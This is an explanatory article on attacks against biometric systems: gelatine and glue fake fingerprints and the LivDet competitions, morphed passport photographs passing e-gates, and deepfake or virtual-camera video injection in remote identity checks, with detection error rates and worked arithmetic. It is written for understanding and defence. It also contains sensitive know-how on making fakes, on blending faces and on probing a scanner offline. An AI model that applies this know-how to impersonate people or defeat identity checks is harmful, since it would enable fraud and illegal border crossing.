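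## Fake fingerprints and the detection of fakes

To fool a fingerprint scanner, an attacker usually has to make a physical object rather than edit a file. The first demonstration that fake prints can fool recognition systems was in 1998, according to Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022) in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*. In the best-known experiment, described in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) made fake fingers from gelatine, which is cheap and easy to buy, and tried them on 11 fingerprint devices. Some devices took an optical image of the finger, and others had capacitive sensors, which measure small electrical differences between the ridges and valleys of the skin. The devices accepted the gelatine fingers at what the team called "extremely high rates".

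The team copied the ridge pattern in two ways. For some fakes, the owner pressed a finger into a mould. For others, the team used a latent print, the mark a finger leaves on a surface such as glass. Few victims would help someone copy their prints, although an employee might do so to let a colleague clock in for him, so the first method mainly shows how good a copy can be. An attacker using the second method needs only something the victim has touched.

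Matsumoto and colleagues found that patents already described ways to check whether a finger was alive, but that manufacturers usually did not say whether their products used them.

### Why a good matcher accepts a good copy

A fingerprint matcher compares ridge patterns, especially the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Designers measure its false acceptance rate by presenting other people's real fingers. This test measures how well the matcher tells people apart, but not whether it can detect ridges made of gelatine. A copy with the right minutiae matches because it contains the information that the matcher uses. The matcher also has to tolerate dry skin, dirt and uneven pressure, so it tolerates small flaws in a copy too.

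*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest round of LivDet, a competition for programs that detect fake fingerprints. The most accurate complete system wrongly accepted only 0.11% of other people's real fingers, but it accepted 16.47% of fakes despite including a detector for them.

Presentation attack detection is the part of a biometric system that tries to tell fakes from live traits. Hardware methods add sensors that detect signs of life, such as sweat, blood flow or blood pressure, or that image the layers beneath the skin's surface. Software methods examine the ordinary scan for signs of sweat from a living finger, or for the bubbles and rough ridge edges that a cast may have. Early programs measured textures that their designers had chosen, but most recent ones use neural networks trained on labelled scans of live fingers and fakes. Software methods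 are more common because they don't require a special sensor (Fei, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*). But a fake's flaws depend on its material and its maker's skill, so a network trained on some kinds of fake may miss others.

### How the standard counts errors

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing detectors of fakes, defines separate rates for the detector and for the complete system. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), here the miss rate, is the share of presentations of one type of fake that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), here the false-alarm rate, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks. For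 the complete system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of presentations of one type of fake that get past the detector and match the victim.

Suppose a fake matches its victim 60% of the time and the detector misses 5% of such fakes. If the two errors are independent, the complete system accepts 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of attempts. The figure rises to 5% if all the fakes the detector misses also match, and falls to zero if none of them do. Micheletto and colleagues found examples of both tendencies in the 2021 competition. Fakes made of glue-like materials often got past both the detectors and the matchers, while fakes made of Body Double, a silicone, matched well but were easy to detect.

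The miss rate and the accept rate each refer to a single type of fake, meaning one recipe and material. For attackers with a given level of skill and resources, the standard uses the rate of the most successful type. Its introduction illustrates why with two systems, each tested on ten types of fake. One detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get past it every time. It would be the better system only if attackers could be kept from using that type.

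Real products have milder versions of this problem. LivDet has also tested complete fingerprint devices by having people present fakes to them. The best device in 2017 missed 1.62% of fakes overall but 10% of those made of Play-Doh, a children's modelling clay. A device tested in 2015 missed 6.29% overall but 28% of the Play-Doh fakes, partly because of their colour.

### Fakes that the detector has not seen

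The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have run LivDet about every two years since 2009. In the main contest up to 2021, the organisers gave participants labelled scans for training, then tested the submitted programs on new scans. The table shows the average results of the three best programs in each edition, as reported by Micheletto and colleagues.

| Edition | Materials of the test fakes | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
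|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | same as in training | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| 2011 | same as in training | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| 2013 | same as in training | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| 2015 | some absent from training | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2017 | all absent from training | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | all absent from training | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2021 | all absent from training | 1.1% | 27.0% |

The organisers introduced new materials in 2015 because they suspected that participants had tuned their programs to the few materials used until then. For several years, the programs seemed to detect fakes made of new materials well. Neural networks, which won for the first time in 2015, probably contributed, since error rates fell while the test became harder. But the 2017 test was easier in two other respects, because some people had contributed scans to both the training and the test data, and a novice had made some of the fakes.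 Fakes made of liquid Ecoflex, a silicone-based material, were very easy to detect that year but no easier than the others in 2019, after the organisers had dropped both conditions.

In 2021, the average miss rate rose to 27%. Half of the test fakes came from a new method called ScreenSpoof, which starts from photographs of the prints people leave on their phone screens. Fakes made from latent prints had posed little threat to detectors in 2013, but the ScreenSpoof fakes were about as effective as those made with the owner's help, and sometimes more so.

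The new method does not explain the whole increase, because the three best programs still missed an average of 17.13% of the fakes made with the owner's help. Micheletto and colleagues suspect that the programs also did worse because they had not trained on glue fakes. The 2021 training data contained only silicone and rubber fakes, while in earlier years it had included wood glue. The programs most often missed fakes made of Elmer's glue and a glue-like mixture. Programs in the 2019 test, which had trained on wood glue, detected the same mixture much more often. This is not a controlled comparison, because different programs took part in the two years, but it fits the explanation well. The miss rates of the three best programs in 2021 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

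### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 edition of the competition also measured speed (*LivDet2023*, 2023). In 2025 the organisers made the competition more realistic by supplying no training data, so participants had to choose their own and declare it. Only three systems for ordinary scanners took part. The table shows how often each complete system made the two kinds of error. The last column adds the two rates, following a measure introduced in the 2023 edition of the standard. Adding them prevents a system from looking secure merely because it rejects everyone.

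| Entry | Fakes accepted | Rightful users rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 0.22% | 99.69% | 99.9% |
| Dermalog | 50.69% | 18.84% | 69.5% |
| JIIOV | 16.47% | 19.16% | 35.6% |

UNIFESP's detector was reasonably good by itself, but the complete system rejected nearly every rightful user. On one scanner, Dermalog's program missed 98% of the fakes made with the owner's help in this contest but only 1.24% in another contest of the same competition. Orrù and colleagues do not explain the difference, which looks more like a problem with calibration or the submission than a measure of the detector's ability.

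JIIOV's detector missed about 7% of the fakes made with the owner's help and between 46% and 49% of the ScreenSpoof fakes, depending on the scanner. Orrù and colleagues conclude that detectors still generalise poorly to unknown attacks. That may not be the only reason for the higher miss rate, because JIIOV had trained on data from the 2021 competition, where ScreenSpoof fakes first appeared. These fakes may have fewer detectable flaws. How a fake is made matters as well as its material. In one subset, JIIOV missed 8.4% of latex fakes made with the owner's help and 57.9% of latex fakes made from prints left on phone screens.

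A change of sensor can reduce accuracy as much as a change of material. Dermalog also entered a program for fingerprints photographed with a phone. It classified at least 95% of images correctly on three phone models. On a Huawei phone that was not in its training data, accuracy fell to 56% because the program rejected 93% of genuine fingers.

The 2025 competition also included scans of fakes that the organisers had digitally altered so that a stand-in network would classify them as genuine. On one ScreenSpoof material, these changes raised JIIOV's miss rate from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's miss rate stayed below 7% on every material. The organisers did not test whether an attacker could make a physical fake with the same effect.

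Fei and colleagues' 2026 detector performed better on the 2021 LivDet data. They noticed that existing networks relied mostly on the parts of a print where the ridges were clear. When they retrained one network only on the parts it had ignored, its accuracy on such parts rose from 57% to 85%, which showed that those parts also contained useful evidence. Their own network measures how clear the ridges are in each part of the print and analyses the unclear parts in more depth.

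With the threshold set so that 1% of the fakes got through, this detector rejected 14.6% of genuine fingers. Fei and colleagues compare this with 20.39% for their own previous method, but another method in their comparison rejected only 16.22%. This false-alarm rate was between 3% and 4% for fakes made with the owner's help and 31% for ScreenSpoof fakes on one scanner. For prints with unclear ridges, it was 42%, down from 77% with their previous method.

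Even these figures are optimistic, because the 1% threshold was calculated from the test fakes themselves. Someone who installs a scanner cannot calculate it from materials that attackers have not used yet, and a threshold based on familiar fakes may let through more than 1% of new ones.

### What a laboratory test establishes

A laboratory that follows the ISO/IEC standard has to describe the product, its settings and the types of attack it tested. The result shows how often those fakes succeeded against that configuration when those testers presented them. This can help buyers check a manufacturer's claim and spot a product that a known fake fools easily.

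An error rate measured on one type of fake does not apply to other types. According to ISO/IEC, the age, thickness, moisture and mixture of a material can all affect the detector, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of types. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates would still not apply to the next new material. Another laboratory may also get different rates for the same type, since making and presenting fakes both depend on skill and practice. Even a slight change to the product's hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

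Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about how often a detector misses fakes. If a laboratory presents one type of fake 150 times and none gets through, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is greater if the laboratory reused only a few fakes, because repeated tests of one fake provide little information about others made to the same recipe.

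The standard also excludes the security of the system as a whole. A product can pass a test of its detector and still let an attacker bypass the scanner, reset the account or enrol his own finger. A related standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) covers more of this gap. It sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, and adds penetration testing, in which evaluators vary the fakes to look for weaknesses. This is closer to how an attacker would work, but the results depend on how inventive the evaluators are. LivDet offers a buyer even less assurance, and its organisers say on its website that the competition is not an official quality certification.

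### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails once can try again unless the system stops him. If each try has a 3% chance and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.97^n

For 20 tries this is about 46%. But tries are not independent when the attacker keeps using the same fake, because a detector that once caught it by a bubble or a smooth, sweatless surface will probably catch it again. In the extreme case, the detector always misses one fake in twenty and always catches the other nineteen. An attacker with a single fake then has at most a 5% chance of getting in, however often he tries.

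The dependence can also help the attacker. If he has found a material that the detector never catches, only the matcher can stop him, and his fake matches 60% of the time. The table compares the three cases and assumes that the matcher's result varies independently from try to try, as it might when the attacker presses at a slightly different angle.

| Tries allowed | All tries independent | One fake, same detector verdict each time | Material the detector always misses |
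|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| 3 | 9% | 4.7% | 94% |
| 5 | 14% | 5% | 99% |
| 20 | 46% | 5% | almost 100% |

A retry limit helps most against an attacker who brings many different fakes and does not know which will work. Allowing five tries instead of twenty cuts the attacker's chance of success from 46% to 14%. The limit does little against someone who has already found a material that works well. An attacker can find one without using up the victim's tries by buying the same scanner, enrolling their own finger and practising with copies of it, much as Skylight tested files on its own copy of Cylance's antivirus. A system could ask for a second trait, such as a face, though the attacker might then need to fake only one of the two.

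A published accept rate is hard to use without knowing what counted as one attack. The standard allows an attack presentation to be a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts. A system that accepts 3% of single attempts could accept 14% of five-attempt transactions, so the published rates of two products may not be comparable.

The limit on tries also affects legitimate users. JIIOV's system rejected 19% of genuine comparisons, so with one try allowed it would lock out about one user in five. With three tries, the share would fall to 0.7% if failures were independent. But legitimate users who fail once tend to fail again. People with dry or worn fingertips may fail all three tries, and a stricter limit would mostly lock out the same people repeatedly.

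## Morphed photographs in passports

In face morphing, the stored photograph is fake and the traveller shows the camera his own face, whereas an attacker with a fake finger shows the scanner a copy of a genuine stored fingerprint. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with the example of a man who is wanted by the police and cannot travel on his own passport. He needs an accomplice with a clean record, preferably one who looks like him. They blend portraits of both men into one picture, called a morph, and the accomplice applies for a passport with it. If the official accepts the picture, the state issues a passport that both men can use and that passes every check for forgery, because the document itself is genuine.

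An automated border gate (an e-gate) compares the photograph on the passport's chip with a live picture of the traveller. The morph therefore has to look enough like the accomplice to satisfy an official, and enough like the criminal for the gate's software to match the two pictures.

### Why one photograph can match two people

A face matcher turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Similar faces have points that are close together. The matcher accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their points is below a limit, or equivalently, if their similarity is above a threshold.

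The limit can't be very small, because photographs of the same person also differ as pose and lighting change and the face ages. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, illustrate ageing with pictures of one man taken between 2002 and 2022, which become less similar over time.

Suppose the limit is 10. On an ordinary day, pose and lighting put a traveller's live picture 5 units from his passport photograph, and ageing can raise this to 9.5. The criminal and the accomplice are 16 units apart, so the criminal cannot use the accomplice's ordinary photograph. But an even blend of the two faces lies about 8 units from each. If pose and lighting shift a picture in a different direction from a change of person, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from each man's live picture to the morph:

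√(8² + 5²) = 9.4

Both men pass. The table shows the same calculation for other blends, and for an accomplice who looks more like the criminal.

| Passport photograph | Distance for the accomplice | Distance for the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Men 16 apart, ordinary photograph | 5.0 | 16.8 |
| Men 16 apart, even blend | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Men 16 apart, 30% criminal | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| Men 12 apart, even blend | 7.8 | 7.8 |
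| Men 12 apart, 30% criminal | 6.2 | 9.8 |

The attacker in the Cagliari experiment had to move a stored face template towards his own face step by step, but a morph is a blend of two people's faces from the start.

A stricter limit of 9 would stop the even blend of the men who are 16 apart, but it would also reject the rightful traveller whose face has aged, and it would still accept the even blend of the two look-alikes. Close relatives are the extreme case. Slides from NIST show two leading matchers accepting pairs of twins and sisters as one person, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

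A more accurate matcher may not help either. Testers usually set the limit based on how often the matcher confuses two different people, not how closely it groups pictures of the same person. If better software reduces the effect of pose and lighting from 5 units to 3 but the limit stays at 10, the distance to the even blend falls from 9.4 to 8.5, and both men pass more easily. An operator could then tighten the limit to 8, which would stop this morph, but the look-alikes would still pass at a distance of 6.7.

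NIST's measurements fit this reasoning. Rank One Computing's matcher wrongly rejected 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023, according to slides by Grother and colleagues. Yet Mei Ngan of NIST found that the matchers of five leading developers, including Rank One, had improved little if at all in resisting morphs over seven years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a matcher would resist morphs if it could distinguish similar but subtly different people. Ngan likewise hopes that solving "the twins problem" would make morphing go away, but the matchers in these tests had not solved it.

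### Tests on commercial matchers

Ferrara and Franco, two of the three people who described the attack, later tested it on three commercial matchers that had been among the best in NIST's accuracy tests. In *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (2022), they followed the European border agency's guidelines for e-gates and set each matcher to accept at most one ordinary impostor in 1,000. They counted an attack as successful only if the morph matched both people whose faces it combined.

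On 80 morphs that researchers had carefully retouched by hand, the attack succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the matcher. The success rate was 46% to 69% in a harder test, which used 2,045 morphs and live pictures taken under simulated e-gate conditions, with less even lighting. Printing and scanning the morphs, as happens when someone applies with a paper photograph, lowered the average success rate only from 55% to 52%.

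The proportions of the blend mattered most. In the e-gate test, equal blends of the two faces succeeded 80% of the time on average, while those with only 30% of one face succeeded 32% of the time. A picture with more of the criminal's own face is more likely to pass the gate but less likely to pass the official. Ferrara and Franco found a way of mixing the faces that raised average success rates from 16–44% to 78–88%. They could see no difference in the picture, but they did not test it on passport officials.

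Morphs made by neural networks were less effective at the time than those made by the older method of aligning and blending two photographs. A matcher accepted between 81% and 94% of the morphs from one of the best neural methods, its developers reported, and at least 97% of those from the older method.

### What officials notice

People find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, and an official has to compare a stranger's face with a picture 3.5 centimetres wide. Ferrara and Franco cite several studies in which realistic morphs fooled even experts. In NIST's guidelines for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman. A blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot, and a blend of siblings is harder still.

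Poor morphs contain visible mistakes, such as double reflections in the eyes or patches of mismatched skin, but retouching can remove these, and printing and scanning the image hides more. The guidelines therefore also include comparing the traveller's scars, moles and ear shape with the photograph. None of these features is conclusive, since a scar, for example, may be newer than the photograph. The Norwegian ID Centre trains government examiners to detect morphs, but Ngan and Grother give no figures for how much the training helps.

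In known cases, officials have missed some morphs and caught others. In September 2018, the German magazine Spiegel reported that a member of an activist group had obtained a German passport with a photograph that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka's *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms* lists this case and a report by Matjaž Torkar, a police commander at a Slovenian airport, who told a NIST conference in November 2022 that Slovenia had detected over 40 cases since 2020.

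Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* gives more of Torkar's account. The first cases were several passengers on one flight who had got through e-gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them. Unlike the wanted criminal in the 2014 story, the people with morphed passports were trying to reach Canada to claim refugee status, and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros each.

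Ngan and Grother say that ordinary border and immigration work uncovered the known cases. Successful morphs leave no record, so the forty cases in one small country are a minimum, and nobody knows how common morphs are.

### Detection from one photograph or two

Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph, which may be all that a passport office has when someone first applies. It looks for traces that the blending has left. Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with one that officials know to be genuine. At a border, this is the picture taken live. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the live picture usually shows the criminal. Most differential detectors build on face recognition and look for signs that the suspect photograph contains someone else's features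 as well as the traveller's.

Early detectors missed most morphs at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Slides by Ngan (2022) show that in September 2019, four detectors missed all or nearly all of 323 hand-made morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports that by July 2020, single-image detectors still generally missed over 88% at that rate. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. Most detectors also classified nearly all printed and scanned photographs as morphs, including the genuine ones.

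The table shows more recent results. The first three rows come from figures that NIST published in August 2025, and the fourth comes from Ngan's 2026 update. In the last two, the German company secunet reports its own results in NIST's test on hand-made morphs.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, morphs from software it trained on, best cases | 1% | as few as 0% |
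| Single-image, morphs from unfamiliar software | not stated | can be well over 60% |
| Differential, best cases | not stated | 10% to 28% |
| One of the leading differential detectors, 2026 | 1% | about 28% |
| secunet, differential | about 1% | 18% |
| secunet, differential | about 4% | 6% |

Single-image detectors often miss morphs made with programs they have not trained on, just as detectors of fake fingerprints often miss unfamiliar materials. Differential detectors depend less on how someone made the morph, so their results vary less between morphing programs. secunet says its detector is now good enough to use at borders, but that depends on how many false alarms the border can handle.

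### What an alarm means at the border

Suppose 100,000 people pass through e-gates and ten of them carry passports with morphed photographs (an invented figure, since the true number is unknown). A differential detector that misses 28% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about seven of the ten and stop about 1,000 honest travellers. Only about one alarm in 140 would be real because morphs are so rare, just as most alarms about rare malware are false. At secunet's higher setting, officials would catch about nine morphs but stop 4,000 honest travellers. NIST now compares detectors on its *FATE MORPH* results page at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms.

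An e-gate already rejects some rightful travellers because their faces do not match their passport photographs well enough. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport could loosen the face matcher to make up for the morph detector's false alarms, but this would let in more ordinary impostors. They also suggest skipping the morph check for passports from countries that take the photographs under supervision. Ngan proposed in 2026 that border officials run detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards. That would spare travellers the delay and give some idea of how common morphs are, although someone with a morphed photograph would already have crossed the border.

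When someone renews a passport, the passport office can also search its database of earlier applicants for matches to the new photograph. A genuine photograph should strongly match the applicant's old pictures and nobody else's, while a morph may match two people, each less strongly than usual. When NIST tested this with one earlier photograph per person, the best method caught 74% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% if both people were in the database. It caught 65% if only the applicant was in the database, as when the other person is a foreigner.

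At the first figure, 100,000 renewals that include ten morphs would produce about seven real alarms and 100 false ones, a much better ratio than at the e-gate. But the search depends on earlier photographs being genuine, and is less useful for first-time applicants, whose own earlier photographs are not in the database.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

The attack works only if the applicant controls the picture at some point. The passport office can prevent this by photographing applicants itself, which is the most effective defence according to both Ferrara and Franco and NIST's guidelines. Ngan and Grother describe a version that requires less travel, in which trained and vetted photographers at places such as post offices send the picture directly to the passport office. Unattended photo booths can also send pictures directly, but they need protection against tampering and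 must detect when someone holds a tablet showing a morph up to the camera.

*Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based Morphs?* (Venkatesh et al., 2020) names New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland as countries that let people upload their own picture when renewing a passport online. Many other countries accepted printed photographs. Ferrara and Franco thought in 2022 that all the countries concerned were very unlikely to switch to live capture. The 2025 guidelines recommend live capture. For agencies that will still accept applicants' own pictures, they recommend at least checking the pictures with morph detectors and trained staff.

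Passports issued before a country switches remain valid until they expire. Where passports last ten years, a morph accepted in 2026 could remain in use until 2036. Border officials also have to accept passports from countries that have not switched. For all these passports, the remaining checks take place at the border. Besides differential detection, officials can check fingerprints or iris images, which some countries store in the passport and usually collect in person. A criminal who matches the blended photograph would not match the accomplice's fingerprints.

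## Deepfakes and injected video in remote identity checks

A passport office can stop morphing by taking the photograph itself, but a bank that opens accounts online has to let customers photograph themselves at home, on phones and computers it does not control. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes the usual procedure, remote identity proofing, in which applicants show their face and an identity card or passport to a webcam or phone camera. An impostor who gets through can open an account in someone else's name.

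### From the document to the decision

The applicant first photographs an identity document, and software checks whether it looks genuine. The applicant then takes a selfie or short video. A liveness test (presentation attack detection for faces) looks for signs of a photograph, screen or mask. A face matcher compares the selfie with the document photograph. The system then accepts or rejects the applicant, or refers the case to an employee.

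An attacker can interfere at every step. He can submit a forged document, a stolen one, or a genuine one with a morphed photograph. He can hold a fake face up to the camera, or replace the camera's images with others before they reach the liveness test. If an employee reviews the case, the attacker can try to persuade the employee to approve it. The liveness test and the face matcher usually work on the same images, so someone who controls those images can attack both at once.

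Document checks are a weak point even without any tampering. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking programs in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, using cards from Maryland and California and fakes supplied with the help of its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one program met the minimum targets for both kinds of error. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third program rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

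### Shown to the camera or fed in behind it

In a presentation attack, the camera films what the attacker shows it, while in an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with false data. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a common injection method that uses a virtual camera, a program that a web browser treats as a camera but that supplies any video its user chooses.

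A deepfake is a picture or video in which a neural network has generated or replaced a face. The word describes only how the picture or video was made, so how it reached the system is a separate question.

| Content | Shown to the camera | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording of the victim | recording played on a tablet | recording supplied by a virtual camera |
| Deepfake of the victim | deepfake played on a tablet | deepfake supplied by a virtual camera |

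Most liveness tests were designed to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) lists the evidence these tests use. Paper and glass reflect light differently from skin, and a flat picture has no depth. Screens can add moiré patterns (wavy interference stripes), and printing loses fine skin texture. A mask may look realistic but hides the slight changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat.

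All of this evidence concerns an object in front of the lens, but in an injection attack there may be no such object. If the attacker injects a real recording of the victim, the skin and the shape of the face are real, and the recording may even preserve the pulse. A detector trained to separate live faces from screens, paper and masks then has little basis for flagging it. Yu and colleagues also warn that networks easily learn to rely on shortcuts, such as the frame of a tablet or the background, and an injected video need not contain these cues.

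A liveness test may still catch a deepfake if the attacker's software is bad enough to leave blurred skin or odd movement. As with fingerprints, detectors also have trouble with physical fakes they were not trained on. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested five published detectors on stretchable masks with printed faces, ordered online. When each detector was set to miss 5% of the masks worn by people, on average the best wrongly rejected 2% of genuine pictures and the worst 33%.

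### Detecting a virtual camera

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity-check company Verigram built a detector that identifies virtual cameras by how they respond to changes in settings, without analyzing the picture. The web page requests changes to the camera's frame size and frame rate, then records what the browser reports, what actually changes and how long each change takes. A physical camera usually has to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one only has to run some code. In one pair of sessions on the same operating system and browser, the physical camera took roughly 60 times as long as the virtual one to make several of the changes. It was nearly as quick for others, so the detector has to combine many measurements.

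They trained and tested it on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 sessions with a virtual camera. The table shows the trade-off between the two errors.

| Virtual-camera sessions missed | Genuine sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the number of false alarms as low, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Even the mildest setting rejects one genuine user in seven. At that setting, if 100 of 100,000 sessions used a virtual camera, the detector would catch 90 and reject about 14,600 genuine users, so about one alarm in 160 would be real. They report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results, but give no numbers. They recommend using the detector at a mild setting alongside other checks.

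The test may also have been easier than real use. About 90% of the genuine sessions came from phones and tablets, while 57% of the attacks came from desktop and laptop computers. The detector may therefore have partly learned to tell a phone's camera from a computer's. The figure of 2,812 attacks is a vendor's own count, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues do not say how many came from real fraudsters, so it cannot be used to estimate how common injection is.

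Virtual-camera detection relies on accurate information from the camera. The Verigram team accept that an attacker could falsify this information, but thought it probably wouldn't be worth the effort. That may be true while few companies run such a check. If most banks relied on it, one skilled person could write the necessary software and sell it to other attackers. The method also does not detect attacks that replace the video at a later stage, without a virtual camera.

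### What other defences assume

An identity-check app can require proof that the phone's operating system and the app itself are unaltered. Typically, a chip in the phone signs a statement with a secret key, and the company's server checks the signature. This device-integrity check makes injection harder because the attacker first has to control the software between the camera and the app. It depends on the key staying secret, the statement covering the whole route the video takes, and the applicant having a suitable phone. A web page on an ordinary computer usually cannot offer the same proof. An unaltered phone can still film a mask, so the liveness test remains necessary.

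Another defence is to ask the user to do something an attacker could not have recorded in advance, such as turn their head to a randomly chosen side. This works against a fixed recording if the request is unpredictable and the time to answer is short, but much less well against live face swapping. In one attack that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe, the impostor sits in front of a real camera and software replaces his face with the victim's as he moves. He can follow any instruction that the software can render convincingly, so passing the challenge shows that somebody is responding but not whose face it is.

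Media forensics looks for traces that generation or editing leaves in a video, such as inconsistent lighting or unnatural detail around the edge of a swapped face. It works only if these traces exist and survive compression when the video is sent. It also shares a difficulty with morph detectors, which is that it needs training examples that resemble the output of the attacker's software. An injected recording of the real victim may contain no trace of generation, so remote identity systems also need to check where the video came from.

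Generated faces can still pass a stricter face matcher. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, generated faces that Amazon's face-matching service accepted as the enrolled person 92.8% of the time at a threshold recommended for law enforcement. The attack used at most 100 queries that returned similarity scores.

### The Homeland Security tests

The 2025 rally followed an earlier series, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Both tested document checks, face matching and liveness detection separately. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the main results of the earlier series.

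Face matching did best, with nine of 16 matchers failing to recognise genuine users less than 1% of the time when set to accept one random impostor in 10,000. Impostors demographically similar to the victim succeeded ten times as often, which is more relevant if a fraudster can choose whose document to use. Just over half of the errors occurred when the software tried to extract the face from the document. In the 2025 rally, ten of 16 matchers met the minimum targets and five met a stricter set, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

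For the liveness part of the demonstration, the department recruited 660 people and made more than 1,200 presentation attacks on 21 detectors. Six detectors were active, which required the user to do something such as move their head, and 15 were passive. Two active and two passive detectors stopped every attack. The median detector missed 2% of the screens and printed pictures, but one missed 88%.

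Active detectors rejected more genuine users than passive ones did. The median active detector accepted 85% of genuine users and the worst accepted 41%, while the median passive detector accepted all of them and the worst accepted 62%. Active detectors' error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people, so a bank that adds a challenge for security may turn away a larger share of its older customers.

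Passive detectors had the opposite problem in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 met the minimum target for accepting genuine users, but only one met the target for stopping fakes. That detector, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of fakes and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. Among the six active detectors, one from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3% of fakes and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. Another stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

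These figures cover fakes shown to a camera. The reported results do not include a separate rate for injected video, so even the detector that stopped every fake has not been shown to stop video from a virtual camera.

The components also have to work together. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a Homeland Security evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document check, liveness test and face matcher. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. SAIC is a contractor that sells such testing, so it has an interest in making these results look bad. But Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometrics centre, also reported poor performance, saying that only 5% of the combinations correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate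 users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

The low median is less surprising once the errors are multiplied. A genuine user has to pass all three stages. If each accepts 77% of genuine users and the errors are independent, the whole system accepts:

0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 46%

Three stages that each accept 95% of genuine users would together accept 86%. An impostor must also pass every stage, but one with a stolen genuine document may only have to defeat the liveness test and the matcher.

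### Nine liveness tests on three phones

Staff supervised the picture-taking in the demonstration's test of passive detectors and made sure the light was good. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured how passive detectors perform without these advantages. They photographed 634 paid volunteers in September 2024 with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran the pictures through detectors from nine companies. The companies had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users.

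About half the volunteers sat for pictures in office light and in near darkness, while a staff member guided them and checked the results. All the volunteers used an app that gave on-screen instructions and took the picture automatically, in light about as bright as the office light. The table shows the share of genuine users that each detector rejected on whichever phone gave the worst result.

| Detector | Office light, with staff | Self-capture | Low light, with staff |
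|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
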